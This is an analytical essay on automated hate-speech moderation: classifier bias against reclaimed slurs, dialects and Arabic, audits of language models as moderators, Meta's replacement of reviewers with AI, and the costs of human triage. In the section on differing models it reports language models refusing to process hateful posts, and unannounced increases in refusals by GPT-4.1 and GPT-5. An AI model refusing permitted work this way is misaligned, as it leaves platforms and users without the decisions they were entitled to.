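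Some of these posts also generalise about the group the author blames. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes one by the activist Wysinger, whose podcast often discusses anti-Black racism. In 2019 she shared another person's post that reminded her of the history of lynching, and wrote that white men were "so fragile". Facebook quickly deleted her post as hate speech and warned her that it would ban her for 72 hours if she posted it again.

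This case is less clear-cut than the Belgian woman's. Wysinger made a negative generalisation about people of one race and gender, and a rule that protects every race equally could forbid it. More accurate software might have removed the post just as quickly. Anyone who thinks it should have stayed up may be objecting to the rule rather than the software, as Gorwa and colleagues did when they criticised Facebook's protection of white men.

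### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur for their own use, as a joke, a sign of belonging or a form of defiance. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, examined how software that measures toxicity treats "mock impoliteness", insults that LGBTQ people exchange partly to prepare one another for real hostility. Software that does not account for that purpose can penalise the people it is supposed to protect. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the result by saying that Perspective systematically over-moderates LGBTQ communities.

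That finding is five years old, and Perspective has changed since. Hartmann and colleagues read false alarms from the 2024 tests of commercial services. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of those from OpenAI and none of those from Perspective or Google. Perspective may still have had the problem, because the researchers put 23% of its false alarms in a separate category for slurs, and the datasets may have included few reclaimed ones.

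The Oversight Board's 2025 decision *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concerns a poem that an Instagram user posted as eight images of text. The poem criticised President Javier Milei's government and called on readers to protest. The second image contained two slurs, for gay men and trans women, which LGBTQ people in Argentina have also adopted for themselves. Meta's software detected that image and sent it to a reviewer, who removed it. The software did not detect the fourth image, which contained one of the same slurs.

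The reviewer could see only the second image. The poem's meaning depended on the other seven, so the Board thought it virtually impossible to tell from that image alone that the slurs were allowed. Meta also gave the user a strike, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta reversed the strike and the removal when the Board took up the case.

### African American English

Dialect is a different problem from reclaimed slurs, because the speaker may not be using any word that other speakers of the dialect would find offensive. Gligorić and colleagues cite work, including a 2019 paper by Maarten Sap and others, that links dialect markers to higher toxicity ratings. If annotators who don't know a dialect mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake.

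Researchers at Cornell University tested this in the same year. According to Colorlines, they trained a model on each of five datasets, which had a combined 270,000 tweets. They then ran the models on tweets from a much larger collection. Some models flagged tweets probably written by Black users more than twice as often as those probably written by white users.

The two groups of tweets could have contained different amounts of abuse, so a higher flag rate does not prove a higher error rate. The researchers also had to guess each author's race. Still, the pattern appeared across datasets, and unfamiliar dialect is a more plausible explanation than a twofold difference in abuse.

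More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists, but doesn't show whether it has shrunk. Hartmann and colleagues read false alarms from 2024 and attributed 5–7% of them to dialect at four of the services and 1% at Google. Calculating an error rate for dialect speakers would also require the number of harmless dialect posts that each service did not flag.

### Languages other than English

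The best-known figure on language comes from a Facebook document dated December 2020 that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. EFF repeated it in July 2026, writing that the company's algorithms had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure is about software that looked for terrorist content, not hate speech.

The wording is also easy to misunderstand. The figure presumably means that 77% of the posts the software flagged were innocent, a precision of 23%, because hardly anyone could have used Facebook in Arabic if it had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. This still shows how badly a large platform's private classifier can perform in a language that hundreds of millions of people speak.

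Human reviewers did not always correct such errors. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* describes another of the leaked documents, about a user named El Sokkari. Facebook's algorithms flagged one of his posts, and its reviewers agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff had wrongly taken action on 90% of a set of his posts. Facebook restored them and said it was considering hiring reviewers with more varied language skills.

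"Arabic" is too broad a category. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in north-west Africa, and found annotators who were not native speakers and too little training data. Users found the reporting tools ineffective, so many organised mass reporting to get harassment removed. Mass reporting may help a well-connected victim, but it can also take down legitimate posts.

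The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* points out that classifiers make both kinds of error when they handle a language poorly. A classifier that performs poorly in a dialect may detect little beyond a few notorious words. It will then miss abuse that uses local expressions and flag local jokes or news reports that contain one of those words.

Platforms' published figures have made this hard to check. The Middle East Institute noted that Facebook reported a proactive detection rate of 94.5% for hate speech but gave no success rates for individual languages. The overall rate means that, of the hate speech Facebook acted on, its software found 94.5% before any user reported it. It excludes posts that nobody found, so a platform could reach 94.5% while removing only about 5% of hate speech, the share that Facebook's leaked documents gave for 2021.

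### How Facebook removed the wampum belt

Facebook removed as hate speech a post that an Indigenous North American artist made in August 2021. It showed a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work made of shells woven into images. The belt depicted the story of unmarked graves discovered that year at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The artist called the work "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", after a phrase used by the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. In the post, the artist explained the images and said that their sole purpose was to raise awareness.

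The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision makes it possible to tell who or what took each step:

| Step | Taken by |
|---|---|
| Estimating whether the post was hate speech, with low confidence | A classifier |
| Predicting that many people would see the post | A second classifier |
| Sending it for review | Software |
| Removing it the day after it appeared | A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region |
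| Rejecting the artist's appeal | A second reviewer in that region |
| Restoring it after the Board selected the case | Meta |

Software started the process without any user report, but people made both of the wrong decisions. A fully automated system that deleted only posts with very high scores would probably have left the artist's post up, because the first classifier did not give it a very high score.

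The software made the mistake more likely by sending reviewers a harmless post because it might become popular. Reviewing such posts is a reasonable way to limit the spread of real hate, but it also means that powerful art about hate gets more scrutiny than art that few people notice, and each review is another chance for someone to misread it.

The post contained plenty of clues to its purpose, which the artist had explained. The title was in quotation marks, and the comments showed that readers understood. Meta agreed that the removal was an error after the Board took the case. It told the Board that a reviewer would not have needed to know the history to reach the right decision. It couldn't explain why two reviewers had got it wrong, because reviewers don't record their reasons. The Board noted that Meta told reviewers in its internal guidance to lean towards removal when a user's intent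 was unclear, and offered them little help in recognising counter-speech.

Meta also could not say how often it made this kind of mistake. Its reviewers recorded whether each post broke the rules but not whether an exception applied, so the company had no ready-made sample of permitted counter-speech to test. The Board warned that a system could perform well on average and still perform badly on such posts.

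Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts with a precision of 91%, so that 9,000 of the removals are mistakes, including 500 posts of counter-speech. If it left those 500 posts up, its published precision would rise only to about 91.5%, even though the change would matter a great deal to the people who wrote them.

### When both errors affect the same people

The people who most often need to quote, describe or answer hate are often its targets. Luther and colleagues describe how automated systems disadvantage marginalised groups twice, by leaving up attacks on them and by taking down their counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Equalising the total number of mistakes across groups would not solve this, because the two kinds of error don't cancel out. If a platform misses ten attacks on Belgians and removes ten posts by Belgians complaining about attacks, both sets of errors harm Belgians.

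Missed hate can do lasting damage. *Coping with online racism* cites research in which online racism helped explain psychological distress among minority adults, even after the researchers accounted for offline racism. This is a correlation, and people in distress might also notice or remember more abuse. Still, it is some evidence that online hate adds to what its targets already experience elsewhere.

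Hate can also discourage people from answering it. Luther and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to it deters people from joining public discussion or revealing parts of their identity. Researchers in Romania, in *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024), showed people Facebook content attacking Roma, with different degrees of hatred and different comments, and asked how willing they would be to act. The paper calls the result a silencing effect. If hate discourages people from replying and software removes some of the replies they do write, readers will see less opposition to hate than there really is.

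Users whose posts are wrongly removed as hate speech lose the post and are also accused of hate speech. The Oversight Board wrote that telling someone who is raising awareness of mass atrocities that their post is hate speech is an affront to their dignity, and that it may lead to self-censorship, particularly when the platform rejects their appeal. In an experiment that followed the study of the neighbourhood network, just seeing posts about racism suppressed gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it.

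## Large language models as moderators

A platform that wants its classifier to recognise quotations has to collect and label more examples, then retrain it. With a large language model, the platform can instead write the exception into the prompt as a policy, such as "Remove posts that compare a nationality to insects, but leave up posts that quote such insults to report or condemn them." It then adds the Belgian woman's original post about her landlord. The model might answer "Leave up", with a sentence explaining that she is reporting someone else's words.

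Researchers call this method policy-as-prompt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, report that platforms are turning to it as Jigsaw retires Perspective.

Some systems return a number instead of a written answer. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, receives a policy and a post and produces raw scores for "Yes" (the post breaks the policy) and "No". If these scores are a and b, the probability of a violation is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73. The platform then has to choose a threshold, as it does with a classifier.

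### What a written policy can fix

Platforms can change their rules much faster with a large language model than with a classifier. When Meta dropped "I hate" from its list of banned expressions, updating a classifier would have required new labels, while a language model only needs the new list.

Large language models also need fewer labelled examples, or none. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), prompted models depend less on labelled data and are more sensitive to context, but have their own biases, which come from their training data and from the way developers adjust their behaviour. Old labels can still influence these models. Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If those reviewers often mistook quotations for hate, the models may have learned to do the same.

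A language model can read far more context than most classifiers. A platform could show it the whole thread under the Belgian woman's post, or all eight images of the Argentine protest poem. But the platform can't supply what it doesn't know, such as the woman's nationality. A longer prompt also doesn't resolve disagreement about what the rule should be.

Chance and Chang cite research in which capitalisation, punctuation and the order of examples in a prompt affected performance. A platform that rewords one rule for clarity might therefore change its decisions on posts unrelated to that rule.

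GPT-5.1's low precision in the Twitter audit suggests that the rarity of hate speech remains a serious problem if a language model reads every post. Rarity matters less if the model only checks posts that a cheaper classifier has flagged. The hypothetical classifier with 21% precision flagged 2,610 hateful posts and 9,971 other posts per million. Suppose a language model confirmed 95% of the hateful posts and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others. The platform would remove about 2,480 hateful posts and 500 others, a precision of 83%.

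That would be a large improvement, and I think it is the best reason to take language models seriously as moderators. But 5% is probably optimistic, because the posts that a classifier wrongly flags are disproportionately insults and quotations, which are also hard for a language model to judge. If the model wrongly confirmed 30% of those posts, precision would be only 45%.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

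Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of a written policy, because the same sentence can be an attack or a sign of affection depending on who writes it. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (used against gay men) and the b-word (used against women). Nearly all the posts came from Twitter or DynaHate, a research dataset. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote, they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

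Eight of the nine systems formed four pairs, each with a general-purpose model and a system built for moderation. The ninth, Perspective, was a baseline.

| Developer | General-purpose model | Moderation system | What the moderation system returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation | Scores for hate, harassment and other categories |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | A safe or unsafe verdict and a type of hazard |
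| Google | Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma | The probability that a post breaks a supplied policy |
| Allen Institute for AI | WildLlama 7B | WildGuard | Yes-or-no flags, including one for harmful requests |

The basic prompt told a model that it was a content moderation assistant and asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. It also asked for a short reason and the context, chosen from eight options such as quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. A longer prompt defined all of these terms, describing reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang used a simpler test for systems that could not answer such questions, counting a flag as a verdict of "derogatory".

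Agreement with the annotators was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. A program that labelled every use as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only with the longer prompt.

WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts. Its accuracy was 37%, slightly worse than the 41% it would have achieved by flagging every post. Its developers built it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does that job. But platforms increasingly reuse such tools for other purposes.

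Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. It should have done better, because its published policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for personal characteristics, and friendly use of a slur within a group does neither.

Chance and Chang expected the general-purpose models to handle nuance better than the specialized moderation models, but neither type consistently outperformed the other. GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, while ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2.

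#### Adding an exception to the policy

The ShieldGemma result is the most useful for a platform that hopes to fix its mistakes by editing the policy. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation, and the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 45% to 64%. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.13 for derogatory posts and 0.15 for reclaimed ones.

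The new sentence worked partly like a higher threshold. The model flagged fewer posts of both kinds, and the F1 score rose because most posts in the collection were reclaimed. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have scored 74%.

The longer prompt had mixed effects on the other models. Most of the decisions it changed in Gemma 2 were corrections, but in Llama 3.1 and WildLlama it generally introduced more errors than it removed. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had no editable policy text in the test, so a platform that found these mistakes would have had no comparable way to correct them.

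The models' written explanations were not much help in judging their decisions. With the longer prompt, the explanations contained many words from the definitions, whichever label the model assigned. They were also very similar across models, even where the decisions differed. If a model removes the Belgian woman's post with the explanation that it "dehumanises people by nationality", this may sound like careful application of the policy, but it doesn't account for the fact that she was quoting.

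Models also struggled to identify the context. With the longer prompt, Gemma 2 chose the annotators' category 41% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. WildLlama fell from 28% to 5% because it put everything into three of the eight categories. The eight categories include quoting a slur and recalling a time when someone used one, which are close to what the Belgian woman was doing.

#### How much the audit proves

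The annotators' instructions were to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt left that out. Without that information, a model could reasonably classify a post as hostile. The omission makes the basic results look worse than they should, but it doesn't explain the poor results with the longer prompt, which included the assumption. Because the longer prompt also added definitions, the test can't show which addition made the difference.

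The labels are also a little crude. Annotators could mark a use as one of two kinds of reclamation or as neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. Quoting a slur to complain about it doesn't fit well as either reclamation or derogatory use.

With only 100 posts per slur, the differences between individual models are uncertain. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, including several versions of GPT-5. A newer model might make better use of the same instructions, though it still couldn't determine who wrote a post just by interpreting the text better.

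Instructions worked better when researchers taught GPT-4 the difference between using and mentioning hateful words, perhaps because the evidence for a quotation is often in the text, whereas the evidence for reclamation may be a fact about the author. Chance and Chang suggest sending categories that depend on such facts to human reviewers and letting communities help write the policy.

### Different models, different decisions

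The inconsistencies that Fasching and Lelkes found in 2025 suggest that two platforms with the same policy may still remove different posts if they use different language models. *xList-Hate* concludes more broadly from earlier research that prompted models do not share a single, stable concept of hate speech.

*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) prompted four language models to adopt different Myers-Briggs personality types and label three hate-speech datasets. Both the personality and the choice of model affected the results. Ministral-8B's rate of disagreement with the labels in one dataset was often 70% or higher. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce only about 50% disagreement, so the model was probably applying a different definition from the annotators, or something had gone wrong with the test. Platforms are unlikely to assign personality types to their moderation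 models, and Ministral-8B is a small model, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

A detailed policy can help. Chance and Chang cite *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) as evidence that putting a policy in the prompt improves performance and reduces refusals. Unlike ordinary classifiers, a language model may refuse to process a hateful post, and the platform then needs another way to decide what to do with it.

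Refusals can also change without warning. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Across the systems they monitored, 1.2–3.9% of the material triggered a refusal or a flag. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues classed both as changes that OpenAI had not announced.

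How a model repeats an encyclopedia article is only indirect evidence of how it would moderate, because judging someone's post is a different task. But if a platform rents a model from another company, its moderation decisions could change while its written policy stayed the same, and the platform might not notice unless it kept testing the model on the same posts.

### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

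In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they had consistently outperformed its existing moderation methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta also planned to rely less on outside contractors such as Accenture.

The early results Meta published were impressive but did not cover hate speech. Its systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but gave no accuracy figures for those languages. It said the systems could adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures. People would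 still play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, attributes these figures to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, an insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some staff also complained that Meta lacked good measures of the models' performance, a criticism Meta rejected. The Financial Times's sources thought the main aim was to save billions of dollars, but Meta denied this and said the aim was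 better quality.

In November, however, employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré quotes one employee who said that even people with a contact inside Meta now found it very difficult to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case. Another tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the company had disbanded them.

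Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a second summary of the Guardian's reporting. Harrison Dupré's summary implies smaller cuts, with some teams keeping half or two thirds of their staff. The 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included platform-integrity staff, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, a network of digital-rights groups, fears that the effects will be worst where Meta's moderation was already weak.

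The employees may well be right, but their accounts can't show how common the mistakes are. People who deal with difficult cases see a lot of failures and few of the routine decisions that go well, and some of them have reason to worry about their jobs. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the earlier rate. Some of that rise could be due to more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't separate takedowns for hate speech, or those involving language models, from the rest.

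### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta responded to the employees by claiming that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and find 10% more violations. This is the most prominent comparison between working moderators and language models in 2026. Independent comparisons are hard to find, so what Meta tested matters a great deal.

Meta described the November figures as coming from its latest tests, but it had given the Financial Times the same two figures by June. The later tests may have produced identical results, or Meta may have repeated old ones. It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and, according to the June reports, told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Since models can disagree so much about the same post, a result for one may not hold for the other.

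The average could also hide worse performance on hate speech. In the invented example below, reviewers and language models each decide the same set of posts:

| Type of post | Reviewers' mistakes | Language model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and spam | 900 | 720 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The language model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on hate speech. It could similarly outperform reviewers in English but do worse than them in Maghrebi Arabic, so Meta's figure and the employees' complaints could both be accurate.

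Meta's March results give this possibility a little support. If the later average included sexual solicitation, where mistakes had fallen by more than 60%, the remaining categories must have improved by less than 13% on average, and some might have got worse. This inference assumes that the two sets of tests are comparable, and Meta has not published enough to show whether they are.

Testing the models on posts that other software has already flagged would also give different results from testing them on a random sample. Flagged posts would test the models as replacements for reviewers, which is how Meta is using many of them, but would provide little evidence of how well the models would work if they scanned every post. Even if a language model improved on the invented classifier by the same margins, with 13% fewer false alarms and 10% more hate detected, precision would rise only from 21%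 to about 25%.

The comparison also depends on who decided which answers were mistakes. If experts with plenty of time and the full conversation set the correct answers, beating ordinary reviewers would be a real achievement. If the correct answers came from reviewer decisions like those Meta used for training, the test would partly measure how well the models had learned those reviewers' habits. The models and reviewers could then misunderstand counter-speech in the same way, and the test would count their answers as correct.

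A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If mistakes per decision fell by 13% but the system made over 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise. The number of decisions could easily grow that much when each one becomes cheaper.

### The autumn election errors

In October 2026, Meta restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States and blamed errors in its systems. None of these cases appears to involve a language model misreading hate speech, though critics understandably connected them with the replacement of moderators by AI.

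| Account | What happened | Rule or explanation | Was hate speech the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president | Meta restricted his accounts and, his campaign said, the sharing of some posts | "Technical errors"; no content rule reported | No sign of it |
| No Kings, a US protest coalition | Meta suspended its Instagram account | Unusual activity that looked automated | No |
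| Angie Nixon, a US Senate candidate in Florida | Meta suspended a campaign page on Instagram | "Account integrity" | No |

Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its evidence included a translation error in which Meta's software turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" (future prisoner) into "Flávio future president!!" According to a Brazilian newspaper report cited by Wallace, Meta staff acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's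 technical explanation. Lula won the election on 25 October.

The No Kings Instagram account went down at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October, during a national day of protest and early voting. It was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). Meta first said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency could trigger its automated systems. The next day it blamed a tool that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude and had been reading profiles and posts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that Instagram's engineers traced the suspension to this "reading". The language model was therefore the apparent cause of the suspicious traffic, not the moderator. The coalition said that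 Meta's explanation didn't "add up".

Ten days later, a week before the election, Nixon's campaign lost its page for Latino voters while posting from a rally. The page was back by early the next morning. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reproduces the notice, in which Meta said that the account or its activity broke the rules on account integrity and did not accuse the campaign of hateful speech.

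These cases show how much damage a short suspension can do, though they are poor evidence about whether language models understand hate speech. Ninety minutes offline matters much more to someone organising a protest that afternoon than to most users. The Oversight Board said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. In Brazil, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

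## What human review and appeals correct

Meta's promise of human review within two hours covered the advertising accounts of Brazil's presidential campaigns. No platform could promise that for every post, so each has to choose which posts its reviewers will read. People still make many of the decisions about hate speech. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which lists over 2 million hate-speech removals, 99.75% of which involved a human moderator.

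### How triage works

In triage, a classifier scores every post and software sorts the posts from highest score to lowest. Reviewers work down the list until their time runs out, removing only the posts that break the rule. The platform therefore needs no removal threshold.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 audit of Twitter, gives a formula for that capacity:

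posts reviewed per day = moderators × posts per hour × hours per day / reviewers per post

Under the audit's standard settings, each moderator reviews 100 posts an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators review each post independently. At that rate, 1,000 moderators could review about 267,000 posts a day (1,000 × 100 × 8 / 3). Users were posting roughly 51 million English tweets a day, so the moderators could review about one in 190.

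Triage would serve the Belgian woman better than automatic removal would. The invented classifier scored her complaint about her landlord at 0.91, which would put it near the top of the list, where a reviewer could see that she was quoting him. The landlord's politer post, about not letting Belgians vote, scored only 0.10, so it would rank below huge numbers of harmless posts and no reviewer would reach it. Triage can therefore prevent many wrongful removals, but reviewers can't remove hate that the classifier ranks too low for them to see.

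In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau and colleagues calculated that reviewers working down a list ranked by the best public classifiers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of hate speech. In English, that means 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 19,000 moderators at the audit's settings. Reading the top 10% caught between 70% and 90% of hate speech in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. Reading the top 1% caught 20–40% in most of them.

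A better classifier reduces the number of posts people need to review. In their Nigerian study, Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the top 1% of tweets, about 10,000 a day, could catch up to 60% of hate speech if the platform used a classifier trained on local posts. At the audit's settings, about 38 moderators could review that many. The 60% estimate is based on only about 48 hateful tweets, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

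### What Twitter left online

The audit also checked whether the tweets were still up five months after they were posted. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. The other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and the data don't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them. Twitter therefore removed at most 20.4%, not counting any tweets it caught in the ten minutes or so before the researchers collected the sample.

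Ordinary tweets also disappear, and the audit estimates that being hateful raised a tweet's chance of disappearing by only 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). By contrast, 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared at about the same rate as those that only one had.

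Twitter acted against hate, but much less than against scams. In French, it suspended 9.4% of users who had posted hate and 3.7% of those who had not. In Spanish, the figures were 6.2% and 2.1%. These comparisons involve few hateful users (180 in French and 97 in Spanish), but the audit also found that, after accounting for users' other tweets, posting hate was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of suspension, compared with 4.6 times for scams and adult content. Across all languages, Twitter suspended 8.4% of users who had posted hate and 8.2% of those who had not. These totals hide the difference because Twitter suspended 27% of the Arabic users who had not posted hate, far more than in any other language, and many of them were probably spammers.

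### What more reviewers would cost

The researchers then simulated triage with different numbers of reviewers. To reduce exposure, or how often people see hate, they ranked each tweet by its hatefulness score multiplied by log(1 + engagement). Engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the tweet's first ten minutes. If "Belgians are cockroaches" scored 0.95 for hatefulness but had no engagement, its ranking score would be zero, because log(1) is zero. A tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.60 and an engagement of 20 would have a ranking score of about 1.8, so reviewers would read it first.

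With the number of moderators Twitter reported, triage would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with staffing figures. It would have prevented a fair amount in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. This is only a rough estimate of what Twitter's staff could have done on the day the tweets were posted, because it combines tweets from 2022, staff numbers from 2023 (after job cuts) and a 2024 figure for the share of moderators' decisions that concerned hate speech.

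The audit also estimated the cost of two more ambitious goals, assuming a wage of $20 an hour for English and less for other languages. The percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 global revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | English | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 1.3% (about $66 million a year) | 7.9% (about $400 million) |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 8.2% (about $417 million) | 16.6% (about $843 million) |

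Preventing exposure to hateful tweets takes less work than finding them all, because a small share of them gets most of the attention. In the random samples, 67% of hateful tweets got no response in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of the responses. A platform that wants to find 80% of hateful tweets has to search for many that hardly anyone responded to, which it can ignore if it only wants to prevent 80% of exposure.

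Most of the saving comes from English. In German, preventing 80% of exposure is estimated to cost more (about $21 million) than finding 80% of hateful tweets ($14 million), perhaps because the classifier gave low scores to some popular hateful tweets. The English estimate is uncertain because its sample contained only about 56 hateful tweets, and its confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue.

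### Resources or technical limits

The audit's conclusion that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits" is fairly persuasive for English. The $66 million would pay for about 1,100 full-time positions, which is not extraordinary for a company of Twitter's size. Twitter also removed scams far more often than hate, even though the audit's annotators agreed less about what counted as a scam. Scammers' accounts may be easier for software to find because they are often new and have few followers, but a large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for signs that an account was automated.

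Across all eight languages, the effects of resources and technology are hard to separate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would take 21,665 moderators, about 20,500 of them working in languages other than English. The researchers attribute much of the cost to Arabic and Turkish, where automated detection is poor. A poor classifier ranks more harmless posts above hateful ones, and the platform has to pay people to read them. To find half of the hate in a million posts, the invented classifier flagged about 1,600 posts, while the public classifiers would have to flag about 32,000, so a platform using the invented classifier could find the same amount of hate with a twentieth of the staff.

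Technical limits determined how much moderation cost, and Twitter decided how much of it to pay for. The $400 million covers only wages, not management, training or infrastructure, and only languages that made up just over half of original tweets. Japanese, the second most common language on Twitter, was not among them.

### Assumptions about reviewers, timing and views

In the simulation, reviewers remove every hateful tweet they read, and the researchers don't count the harmless tweets they might remove by mistake. Yet the audit's trained annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50), which is why the researchers assigned three reviewers to each tweet.

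Because hate is rare, reviewers as well as classifiers can remove more legitimate tweets than hateful ones. Suppose that 20,000 of the 267,000 tweets at the top of the list are hateful, and that each reviewer misjudges 10% of tweets. If one person reviewed each tweet, the platform would remove 18,000 hateful tweets and 24,700 others, so 42% of removals would be correct. If three people reviewed each tweet and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and 74% of removals would be correct. But reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. If a quotation is hard to recognise, all three may miss it, as two of Facebook's reviewers did with the wampum belt.

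The simulation also assumes that moderators act quickly, and its treatment of time is slightly circular. It ranks tweets by the responses they got in their first ten minutes, then counts those same responses as exposure that moderation would prevent. A real platform could prevent only later responses, because it would need the early ones to rank the tweets. Early popularity is a reasonable guide to later popularity, but the real reduction would probably be smaller than the simulated one. The simulation also ranks a whole day's tweets at once, whereas real reviewers have to choose what to read without knowing what people will post later that day.

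The researchers had no data on views, and responses are also an imperfect substitute because people can read a hateful tweet without liking or answering it. The ranking formula gives a score of zero to any tweet without an early response, however threatening it is. If the landlord replied to the woman's post with a violent threat and nobody responded to it, his reply would go to the bottom of the list even though she had read it. She could report it, but the simulation leaves out user reports.

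Some assumptions make the cost estimate too high. Platforms have better data than the researchers had, and they often assign only one reviewer to a post. With one reviewer per tweet, each reading 200 tweets an hour (18 seconds per tweet), the cost of preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would fall from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers are accurate, it doesn't show how many more mistakes they would make at that speed.

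### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

Before the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers in spring 2020, its software flagged potentially harmful videos and people then assessed them, according to *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Every quarter, reviewers found that millions of the flagged videos broke no rule, which is direct evidence that human review can catch many false alarms. YouTube did not say how many of these concerned hate speech.

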